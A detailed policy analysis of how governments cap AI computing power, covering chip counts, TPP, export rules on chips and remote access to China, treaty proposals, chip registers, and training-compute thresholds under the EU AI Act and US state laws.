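Suppose a government wants to limit a company to the computing power of 10,000 H100s. It could express the cap in number of chips, aggregate TPP, H100-equivalents or electric power. The table uses the ratings and power figures given earlier for Nvidia's chips, including 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its server and cooling.

| Cap | Most TPP the company could have | What an inspector needs | Easiest way around it |
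|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 540 million, using B300s | A count of the chips | Buy faster chips |
| 158 million aggregate TPP | 158 million | A count of each model and its rating | Buy chips that are better than their TPP suggests |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 158 million by TPP, or 237 million using B300s if the conversion uses 8-bit speed | The same, plus an agreed conversion | Argue for a favourable conversion |
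| 14 megawatts | 250 million, using Blackwell racks | An electricity meter | Buy more efficient chips |

A chip count is the easiest limit to explain and check, since an inspector can compare the chips in the racks with a list of serial numbers. But it gives holders a reason to replace old chips with new ones, and manufacturers a reason to put more dies in each package. An owner of 10,000 A100s would also be at the limit, although those chips have less than a third of the computing power the government meant to allow.

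Aggregate TPP fixes this by weighting each chip by its rated performance. The company could have 31,714 A100s or 2,931 B300s and stay just under the cap. An inspector has to identify each chip's model correctly, which is harder than counting chips, but every chip of a given model has the same published rating.

A cap in H100-equivalents is easier to picture than a cap in TPP but otherwise adds little. If the law defines the conversion by TPP, the two caps are identical. If it doesn't specify a method, the same B300 can count as 2.3 or 3.4 H100s, and a company near the cap will choose the lower figure.

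Power is the only one of the four measures that an outsider can estimate without entering the site. But a legal limit on power would penalize owners of inefficient chips, such as those in Huawei's CloudMatrix. Power readings also exclude chips in storage and don't separate the accelerators' use from that of the ordinary servers and pumps beside them. Power is better used as a check on the other three measures. For example, a site that declares 2,000 H100s but draws 14 megawatts should have to explain why it uses far more power than those chips need.

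### The country allocations of the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to capping chip exports to entire countries in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into tiers. Close allies had no cap, and embargoed countries such as China could expect license refusals. Most other countries each got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

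The allocation equals about 49,900 H100s. Because the cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), a country that waited for the B300 could have imported only about 14,600 chips. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had set the cap at 50,000 chips instead, waiting would have more than tripled the computing power the country could import.

The allocation, however, covered only part of a country's total. According to BIS, TPP counted against it when the Bureau approved a licence, so chips that a country already owned didn't count. A company that became a "national validated end user", a status for operators that met security conditions, got its own allocation in that country, and its chips stopped counting against the country's. Chips for "universal" validated end users, which could build in many countries, didn't count either.

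Small orders also fell outside the cap and could add up to more than it allowed, just as computers below a performance threshold can be clustered to exceed it. A customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, so thirty customers taking the maximum in one year would together have imported more than the country's three-year allocation. According to JD Supra, customers had to certify their orders and tell the Bureau when they reached the yearly maximum, and exporters had to give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more. But a customer could have received the whole yearly allowance in nine shipments, each too small to require notice.

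The allocations were never tested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS formally did so in November 2026, noting that it had never enforced the rule.

### Half of American sales

The January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200, as published in the Federal Register, caps a product's exports to China and Macau at half of its American shipments, both measured in aggregate TPP.

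For a single product, this is simply a chip count. If American customers have received N chips, China may receive n, and each chip has the same TPP:

n × TPP ≤ 0.5 × N × TPP, so n ≤ 0.5 × N

The TPP cancels out. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau describes the limit as half of the product shipped and doesn't mention TPP. Applicants have to report the number of units sold in the United States anyway.

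Measuring the limit in TPP rather than number of chips would matter if officials treated different versions of a chip as one product. Suppose American customers had bought 100,000 of the main version of the H100. Half of their aggregate TPP would be 792 million, which is 50,000 chips of that version or 65,400 of the slower PCIe version. But the rule seems to treat the versions as separate products, each with its own American sales, because it identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power.

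A useful side effect is that a chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its limit, which is half of those sales, is zero. Even if the ratings of a chip like the B30A were low enough, Nvidia could not use this route without first selling the chip to American customers, who have better choices.

However, a seller gets a separate allowance for each product. If Nvidia had shipped a million H100s and a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send China half a million of each. AMD would have its own allowance for the MI325X. The limit therefore grows with the number of qualifying products, and it does not cover chips China gets from Huawei, from smugglers or by renting abroad.

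Retired chips still count toward the American total, so the cap loosens as a product ages. Suppose American customers bought 2 million H200s and had scrapped 1.2 million of them by 2031. The rule is meant to keep China at half the American level, but it would still allow exports of 1 million H200s, or 125 percent of the 800,000 still running in the United States.

A seller may also not know how much of the allowance is left, because the wording covers everything exported to China or Macau by any company, and several server makers may sell the same chip. Only the Bureau, which sees every application, can keep the running total.

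The laboratory tests address a different risk, that the chips in a shipment are more powerful than the application states. The laboratory chooses its own sample and confirms that the chips' ratings are no higher than those in the application. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

Sampling works well for detecting faster chips in a shipment. If 1 percent of a shipment of 10,000 H200s were faster chips, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95 percent of the time. Even if the 100 substitutes were B300s and went undetected, they would raise the shipment's total TPP by only 2.4 percent. The rule doesn't set a sample size, which is an odd omission because the chance of detection depends on it.

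The other half of the calculation is the number of chips sold to Americans, which no test of chips bound for China can confirm. The Bureau relies on the seller's records for that number, though it says it will routinely check what applicants certify.

### Twelve million TPP of remote access

The January limit leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) aimed the November rule at this gap.

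Suppliers need a licence when a data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Covered companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau reviews applications case by case rather than refusing them automatically.

The threshold works out as follows for five of Nvidia's chips.

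| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Their combined memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 | 20,272 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 4,808 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2,539 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2,672 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1,784 |

The H20 row is hypothetical, because H20s apparently do not count towards the threshold. According to WilmerHale, aggregate TPP is the sum for the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, and the H20's low TPP and performance density keep it off that part of the control list. A data centre could apparently rent a Chinese company 50,000 H20s without reaching the threshold, although their combined processing power would be ten times the limit. Because H20s have so much memory bandwidth, even 5,068 of them could generate text for many more users with long conversations than 758 H100s could.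 The rule counts computers together, as GAO's criticism suggested it should, but excludes those that individually fall below the control limits.

The 12 million figure is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence. The two aren't quite comparable, because the old allowance renewed every January, while the new threshold applies to all the computing a data centre provides, regardless of when the chips arrived.

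Suppliers who didn't need a licence must warn the recipient about the threshold, because it also covers chips whose use changes after delivery, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An upgrade can take an operator over the threshold, just as a new customer can. An operator that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company provides 11.1 million TPP, and replacing them with 700 B200s would raise that to 25.2 million.

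One large gap is data centres inside the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule's wording does not cover them, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia would not need one under this rule to rent them in Virginia.

The second gap is a deliberate exemption for computing that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of shops and social media. The exporter must report the arrangement to the Bureau, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. But a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, so somebody would have to look at the programs, not just a chip count or TPP total, to check that a company is using the chips as it promised.

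### Shared, part-time and divided access

The threshold of 12 million TPP is a rate of computation, whereas chips are usually rented for a period of time. The next table applies the threshold to six arrangements that a Chinese company might make for H100s outside the United States. A chip-day is one chip working for one day.

| Arrangement | TPP it can use | Chip-days a year | Over 12 million TPP? |
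|---|---|---|---|
| 700 chips all year | 11.1 million | 255,500 | No |
| 10,000 chips for one day a month | 158 million | 120,000 | Yes |
| A tenth of a shared pool of 10,000 chips | 15.8 million by share, 158 million by reach | 365,000 | Yes |
| A twenty-fifth of the same pool | 6.3 million by share, 158 million by reach | 146,000 | Unclear |
| 400 chips at each of three unlinked sites | 6.3 million per site, 19.0 million in all | 438,000 | No |
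| 51 percent of a site with 1,000 chips | 8.1 million | 186,150 | No |

The part-time customer in the second row does less than half as much computing as the customer in the first, yet only the part-time customer's supplier needs a licence. One defence is that a large cluster can finish in a day work that takes a small one two weeks, which may matter in a crisis, but for a training run that can wait, total computing matters more than speed.

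The fourth row is unclear because cloud companies often place each customer's work on whichever chips are free. Over a year, this customer might use all 10,000 chips, but never more than a few hundred at once. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define remote access. Counting the customer's share seems the more sensible reading, since counting every chip it might use would put almost any customer of a large cloud company over the threshold.

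It is also unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. If ten customers each rent 100 H100s, together they have 15.8 million TPP, but each has only 1.6 million. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to access for "a" company, which suggests ten separate totals. WilmerHale describes it as counting the access that "companies" receive, which suggests a single total. A single total is safer, because separate totals would let a Chinese group stay under the threshold by spreading its rentals over ten subsidiaries. However, a single total could require a licence for a data centre with many small, harmless customers.

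Indirect customers make the total even harder to calculate. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data centre whose customer, from an unrestricted country, trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rents 5,000 H100s and earns 1 percent of its income from a Chinese client, its supplier could count all 79 million TPP or only 1 percent of that, and would reach opposite conclusions about the licence.

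The fifth row tests capacity split between sites. The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. This stops an operator from dividing one cluster into three smaller ones on paper, but it doesn't cover three unrelated operators in three countries. A company using all three sites only to answer users' questions doesn't need to link them, because each can run its own copy of the model. To train one large model across all three, it would have to connect them, but it might do so with its own software without telling the operators.

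The rule also gives honest operators a reason to separate their sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several data centres to consider keeping computing for covered customers separate from computing for other customers.

The last row passes the new test but may still break an older rule. BIS reads the 2023 controls as requiring a licence when a Chinese company uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's total computing power. Whether a company exceeds that limit depends on the size of the site. A company using 510 of 1,000 chips exceeds it, while one using 4,000 of 10,000 does not, although it has almost eight times as much computing power. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that Nvidia had a similar policy of its own, which required 51 percent of a data centre's business to be non-Chinese. A percentage makes some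 sense for deciding whether a data centre is a front for a Chinese buyer, but as a limit on capacity it allows a company more computing power if it rents from a larger data centre.

A limit on average use would handle most of these cases better. Cloud companies generally bill by the hour, so they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. The part-time customer in the second row would average 5.2 million TPP over a month, and the customer with a twenty-fifth of the pool would average 6.3 million, so neither would need a licence. The customer with three sites would average 19 million if the law added up each customer's use everywhere. A regulator worried about short bursts could add a second, higher limit on how many chips a customer uses at once.

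Such a limit would work badly for suppliers, who have to decide whether to ship before anyone has used the chips. Under the existing threshold, a supplier can at least ask a data centre how much capacity it plans to offer. The practical approach is to license shipments by planned capacity and then check operators by recorded use.

### Treaty caps in H100-equivalents

Some proposals would apply a limit on total capacity to every country, including the United States. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition.

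The draft's main hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or networked to work together. Clusters above the threshold would remain legal, but they would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors monitor and would be subject to separate limits on training.

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 253,000 in TPP, a forty-seventh of the American threshold for remote access. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers exactly reach this limit. One server with eight B300s exceeds it, at 27 H100-equivalents, and an NVL72 rack exceeds it tenfold. If the best chip's TPP kept doubling every two years, a single chip would exceed the limit in about 2031. A limit of 16 chips would become outdated in a much worse way, since by then it would allow the computing power of more than 250 H100s.

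The threshold is so low because small clusters add up. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, which isn't enough to train a leading model. A thousand such clusters do about 2 × 10^26, and somebody could try to train one model across them over the internet. The draft would forbid that, but an inspector would have to find a thousand ordinary-looking rooms. Slow links between the rooms would waste much of the chips' time, so the evader would lose performance, as buyers who linked small computers did in the 1990s.

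To make chips harder to hide, the draft would have inspectors track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. Monitoring would cover the production of processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, then packaging and testing, then sale and transport.

Yield has no place in a count of finished chips, but a factory can hide chips from the count by underreporting its yield. Suppose a factory starts a million dies a year and reports that 40 percent work, when the true figure is 45 percent. It can then send out the other 50,000 good dies as scrap. With two dies in each accelerator and a packaging yield of 80 percent, they are enough for 20,000 unregistered accelerators. Inspectors who only compare wafers going in with chips coming out can't detect this, because a 40 percent yield is plausible. They would have to watch the tests and see the failed dies destroyed. Monitoring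 memory factories as well gives them another chance to detect the hidden production, since 20,000 accelerators like the 910C would also need 200,000 stacks of HBM, including those lost in failed packages.

Chips made before the treaty are a bigger problem. Nvidia's 2026 output alone is about 22 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures. If governments registered 99 percent of those, the unregistered 220,000 would be enough for 13,750 clusters at the treaty's limit or one very large data centre. The data centre would draw about 300 megawatts if it used H100s, which is hard to conceal, but thousands of small clusters would be much harder to find.

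### Registering chips and adding up their ratings

A government could both count chips and limit their combined performance. It could register every accelerator's serial number, model, owner and location, and cap the summed TPP of each owner's chips. The register would show how many chips there are and where they are.

A company with 2,000 H100s, 1,000 A100s and 500 B300s has 3,500 chips and 63.7 million TPP. If it replaces the A100s with B300s, its total TPP rises to 112.7 million, but its chip count stays the same. Reporting only total TPP would reveal the increase but give an inspector no chip counts to check against the racks.

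The register also deals with the retired chips that distort the January rule. An owner could remove a chip from its total by proving that the chip was destroyed or sold to another registered owner. Chips in storage would still count toward the total.

Perhaps the best argument for recording chips individually is that the unit used to measure capacity may turn out to be wrong. MTOPS gave way to adjusted peak performance, which would now rank a B300 far below an H100, and TPP already understates how well chips like the H20 generate text. With a register of chip models, officials could quickly recalculate every total by memory bandwidth or some later measure. They couldn't do this with only TPP totals, because many different mixtures of chips have the same TPP.

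National Law Review's list of what the November rule's monthly reports contain doesn't include serial numbers. An official could therefore learn that a company had received 1,000 H100s but couldn't tell whether the 1,000 on its racks were the same ones.

Random checks would keep owners fairly honest. If 1 percent of 100,000 registered chips had gone missing, asking the owner to produce 300 chosen at random would reveal at least one absence about 95 percent of the time. But the checks can't detect chips that were never registered, which is why the factory and import records matter so much. The United States has neither for chips made in China, and a register of Huawei's output would need Beijing's agreement.

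A database of where the world's accelerators are would have real drawbacks. It would need an entry for every resale, repair and replacement, and it would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Exempting owners with few chips would remove most of the paperwork, but the exemption would have to be based on an owner's total across all sites. Otherwise owners could divide their chips into exempt groups, as buyers could have done with small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule.

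A register of owners also doesn't show who is using the chips. A Malaysian company could be well within its own cap while renting all its chips to a customer in Shenzhen. To count rented computing, the regulator would also need the operator's usage records, and would multiply the recorded use by the same ratings. An H100 in a Chinese company's own building would then count in full, and a rented one would count for the share of the month the company used it.

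This combination seems clearly better than either count alone for limiting a rival's total capacity, provided somebody can inspect the chips. Where nobody can, as with Huawei's production today, TPP is still the right unit for a cap, but total TPP has to be calculated from an estimated number of chips.

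## Thresholds on operations used in training

A cap on chips limits how much computation their owner could do. AI safety laws in Europe and several American states instead set thresholds on the number of operations used to train a single model, so regulators can apply them without estimating how many chips anyone produces.

### The laws in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If talks with a developer fail, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, demand access to the model or have the model taken off the market, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus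 On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left these rules on schedule.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 training operations. New York's original version also required a computing cost above $100 million and covered models distilled from ones that met both tests, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that follows California's law much more closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In both states, the heaviest duties now fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how this revenue test replaced one based on compute in New York's law. Some differences remain, such as the deadline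 for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set a national threshold of 10^26 operations and bar states from imposing some duties of their own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

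The US Treasury also uses training operations as a threshold in its rule on investment in Chinese technology companies. The rule prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must report certain deals from 10^23 FLOP. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that neither European nor American regulators have explained why they chose their numbers.

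### Chips, speed and time

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to calculate the total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak rate in FLOP/s and U the average utilisation.

The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 32,500 of them to reach 10^26 operations in that time. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a peak of 800 trillion. At 30 percent utilisation, it does about 1.9 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the developer would need about 53,600.

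| Chip | Peak, trillions of operations per second | Utilisation | Chips needed for 10^25 in 90 days | Chips needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 40% | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| H100 | 989 | 50% | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 30% | 5,360 | 53,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 50% | 3,220 | 32,200 |

In each row the developer reaches the same total and has the same legal duties. Yield and storage don't enter the formula, and an older process node matters only because it lowers H.

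The 32,500 H100s would run for about 70 million chip-hours. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) assumed a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which would bring the cost to $126 million. At that price, New York's original $100 million test would have excluded few models above 10^26 operations, though it would exclude more as computing gets cheaper.

### Parameters and data

A developer can also calculate the total without knowing anything about the chips. For a large language model of the standard "dense" kind, which uses all its parameters for every token, the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation:

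C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta trained Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the model and utilisation of around 41 percent, which gives 4.5 × 10^25 by the hardware method. The second figure is 19 percent higher, probably in part because Meta's chips spent some of those hours stopped or doing other work.

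Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Its training on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the parameters in use are counted, well below the European threshold, and to about six times the threshold if all of them are counted. The Commission offers its shortcut only for dense models. For other models, a developer must calculate the operations in one full training pass and multiply by the number of passes.

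### Permitted error and the operations that count

Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent, provided they document their assumptions. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations after using 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. This margin seems tolerable for a rule that sends models for closer inspection, but it would be far too loose for a hard cap.

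The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, unlike the TPP formula, which multiplies by bit length. Switching to 8 bits therefore doesn't change a model's total operations, but it can shorten the run because chips do 8-bit operations faster. A developer using the hardware method will report half the true total if it trains in 8 bits and measures utilisation against the H100's 8-bit peak, but enters the 16-bit peak in the calculation.

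The guidelines tell developers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then make several exceptions.

| Use of computing | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Calculations that directly update the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
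| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model from which the developer distils this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research whose only result is what the staff learned | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on merging makes it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting one run into several. A developer can keep three models below the European threshold by dividing 2.8 × 10^25 operations equally among them, but if the developer then averages their parameters into one model, all 2.8 × 10^25 operations count toward that model's total.

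The exception for public data is easier to exploit. A developer that spends 2 × 10^24 operations generating training data must count them if it keeps the data private, but apparently not if it publishes the data. The Commission made the exception because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data, which makes sense for data somebody else made but not for data the developer made itself.

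Developers using the hardware method also have to subtract repeated calculations. To save memory, many discard intermediate results and compute them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from about 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, so a count of every operation the chips performed would be a third too high.

In May 2026, the Commission was still offering the July 2025 version of the guidelines, and it says the list of exceptions may change. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested a technical standard for general-purpose models. So the guidelines are the main instructions developers have.

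### Utilisation and failures in large training runs

To measure utilisation, companies usually calculate how many operations the model needs, based on its architecture, and divide that by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The next table gives figures that three companies published in 2024 and 2025.

| Company and model | Parameters | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
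| Meta, Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 to 16,384 Nvidia H100s | 38–43% |
| ByteDance, test of its MegaScale software | 175 billion | 12,288 Nvidia processors | 55% |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascends | Over 50% |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% |

Pangu Ultra is a dense model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using about 1.07 × 10^25 operations. Huawei's older-node chips have already trained a model just over the European threshold, though the excess is within the permitted error. A slower chip needs less data per second to stay busy, so it can reach a higher percentage of a lower peak. Pangu Ultra's 50 percent utilization therefore doesn't mean that an Ascend does more work than an H100. Pangu Ultra MoE is a mixture of experts, so its chips exchange more data and sit idle more often.

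Interruptions take surprisingly little time away from training. During the 54 days in which Meta counted its chip faults, it recorded 466 interruptions, including 419 unexpected ones, or about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the period on useful training, so the average interruption lost it less than 17 minutes. It saved copies of the model frequently and automated most restarts. ByteDance described a production run on more than 10,000 processors that its software restarted over 100 times in several weeks.

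There is less evidence on Ascend failures, and it is less consistent. Huawei has trained its own large models on Ascends, but DeepSeek gave up on training R2 with them. Huawei's engineers know the chips and software better than any customer, so the Pangu figures probably show what the most skilled users can get from Ascends rather than what a typical buyer achieves.

### Why hardware limits shouldn't assume low utilisation

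To count the operations in a finished training run, a developer should use the utilisation the run achieved, accounting for any time lost to failures. A limit on hardware instead has to cover what the owner might do with the chips later.

Utilisation can rise quickly when the software improves. In ByteDance's test, MegaScale reached 55 percent utilisation, while a widely used alternative reached 41 percent on the same number of chips. Huawei raised utilisation for Pangu Ultra MoE from about 19 to 30 percent. Suppose a government allowed a company 53,600 Ascend 910Cs because at 30 percent utilisation they would need 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. If the company's engineers then raised utilisation to 50 percent, the same chips would need only 54 days, and the government couldn't reverse the speedup.

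A discount for measured utilisation would also reward bad software, just as a chip rating based on measured speed would.

No large training run comes close to 100 percent of its chips' peak speed, so counting chips at their peak exaggerates what they can do. The regulator can allow for this when choosing the limit. If it wants to allow 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and expects good engineers to reach 50 percent of peak, it can set the limit at a rated 8 × 10^18 for everyone, without changing any chip's rating. But a chip that physically can't sustain its rated speed, because it overheats, for example, should get a lower rating, which a laboratory could measure.

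### Usable capacity and effective compute

Better training methods let a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations. Researchers adjust for this by using effective compute, which is the number of operations an older reference method would have needed for the same result.

Effective compute differs from usable capacity, which is the rated performance that an owner can power and run. A company that connects 1,000 stored H100s to electricity adds 1,000 H100s to its usable capacity. Its usable capacity stays the same if its researchers halve the operations needed to train a model, but each operation then counts double as effective compute.

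*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train would need about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

A law could set its threshold in effective compute, but officials would first have to choose a reference method and a test of performance. A new technique might halve the operations needed to train a model to write code but do nothing for biology, and its benefit might grow or shrink as models get larger. To measure the gain, a developer would have to train comparable models with the old and new methods, which is expensive at full scale. The best techniques are also trade secrets, so a regulator would have little to check the developer's estimate against.

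Lowering the threshold automatically would be simpler. If it halved every nine months, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 10^25 in two and a half years. But this would treat every developer as if it used the best methods, and it would soon cover small companies whose models were far behind the leading ones.

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim objects to amending it for hardware efficiency, because more efficient chips make 10^25 operations cheaper without changing what those operations do.

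The Commission is under pressure both to raise and to lower its compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, which is an argument for raising it. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law that many models were probably above the threshold, but also that DeepSeek had reached leading capabilities with less compute, which is an argument for lowering it. The threshold should fall as algorithms improve if its purpose is to catch any model as capable as the leading ones of 2023, but rise as developers spend more if its purpose is to pick out the handful of models at the frontier.

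The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it still hadn't committed to a change. The spokesperson also said that capability tests should supplement the threshold. That seems better than using effective compute, since regulators can test the finished model directly instead of inferring its abilities from an adjusted count of operations. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to assess whether the state's definition still fits the technology.

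### Whether the count comes too late

A developer reaches a training threshold only after doing the work, when the model may already be dangerous. But developers plan large runs carefully, because they have to reserve tens of thousands of chips. A company that books 32,500 H100s for 90 days knows roughly how many operations it will use. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that European developers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. California's law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use enough computing to cross its threshold.

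Forecasts are harder for a developer that keeps improving a model after the main run. A model initially trained with 9 × 10^25 operations crosses the American thresholds if later training adds more than 10^25, and the developer may not decide how much more training to do until it sees how well the model performs.

### Whether regulators can trust the developer's figure

The count of training operations comes from the company that the rule would burden. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify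 it.

Using two methods of calculation makes a false total easier to detect, because the total has to be consistent with both. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that it trained on 10,000 H100s for 60 days. The chips could have performed 5.1 × 10^25 operations at their 16-bit peak, so the declaration implies a utilisation of 16 percent. An inspector who knew that similar runs reach around 40 percent would ask what else the chips were doing. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the developer training a second model on the same chips, but that model would need a total as well.

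Heim suggests that cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. To check developers who own their data centres instead of renting, an inspector would need electricity bills, chip purchase records or access to the operator's logs.

### Reinforcement learning and running the model

Older estimates of training compute usually covered only the initial run on a large body of text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training reinforces its successful answers. Counting only the initial run would leave out that compute.

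Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters attempts 10 million problems 16 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the answers takes about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. If the developer trains on the best quarter of the answers, the training updates take another 2.4 × 10^23. Counting only the updates would leave out more than half of the operations.

The legal definitions already mostly cover reinforcement learning. California's names it, along with fine-tuning and other material changes. The European guidelines don't, but they most naturally read as treating the answers a model generates during training as private synthetic data, so the computing used to generate them counts, even for answers that are discarded. The computing used to train the model that scores the answers doesn't count, and this gap could grow if developers put more effort into scoring.

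All these thresholds exclude the operations used to run the finished model for users. If the model in the example produced a trillion tokens a day, it would do another 10^26 operations in 500 days. These operations can make a model more capable, because many models do better on hard problems when they run for longer.

Counting this computing toward the threshold would still be a mistake. The total would depend on how many customers the model had, so a popular customer-service model could exceed the threshold while a more dangerous model with few users stayed below it. Regulators can account for longer reasoning by testing each model with as much time per problem as a determined user could afford. For concerns about somebody running thousands of copies at once, the aggregate limits on hardware are a better tool.

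### The 2023 duty to report large clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds for both training operations and hardware. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone who had or acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI had to report its location and total computing power. This rule covered only clusters whose machines were in one data centre and connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second.

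Since the order counted theoretical capacity, utilisation didn't matter. A cluster idle all year was reportable if its machines were connected, while accelerators still in their crates presumably weren't. The order also didn't weight operations by bit length. About 101,000 H100s reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but only about 50,500 are needed at 8 bits, so an owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

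The two thresholds didn't match very well. A cluster at the hardware threshold, running at 40 percent utilisation, would take 29 days to do 10^26 operations. But the 32,500 H100s that can reach 10^26 in 90 days have a combined 16-bit peak of 3.2 × 10^19, less than a third of the hardware threshold. Their owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The order counted each data centre separately, and two sites with 40,000 H100s each would also have fallen outside the cluster duty.

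One clear advantage of the cluster duty was that owners had to report before they trained anything. It also helped officials check developers' later claims, because the declared totals for all the models trained on a cluster over a given period can't exceed the cluster's peak rate multiplied by the length of that period. President Trump ended both duties when he revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York have since restored a threshold for models, but an inspector who doubts a developer's total still needs to find out how many chips the developer used.
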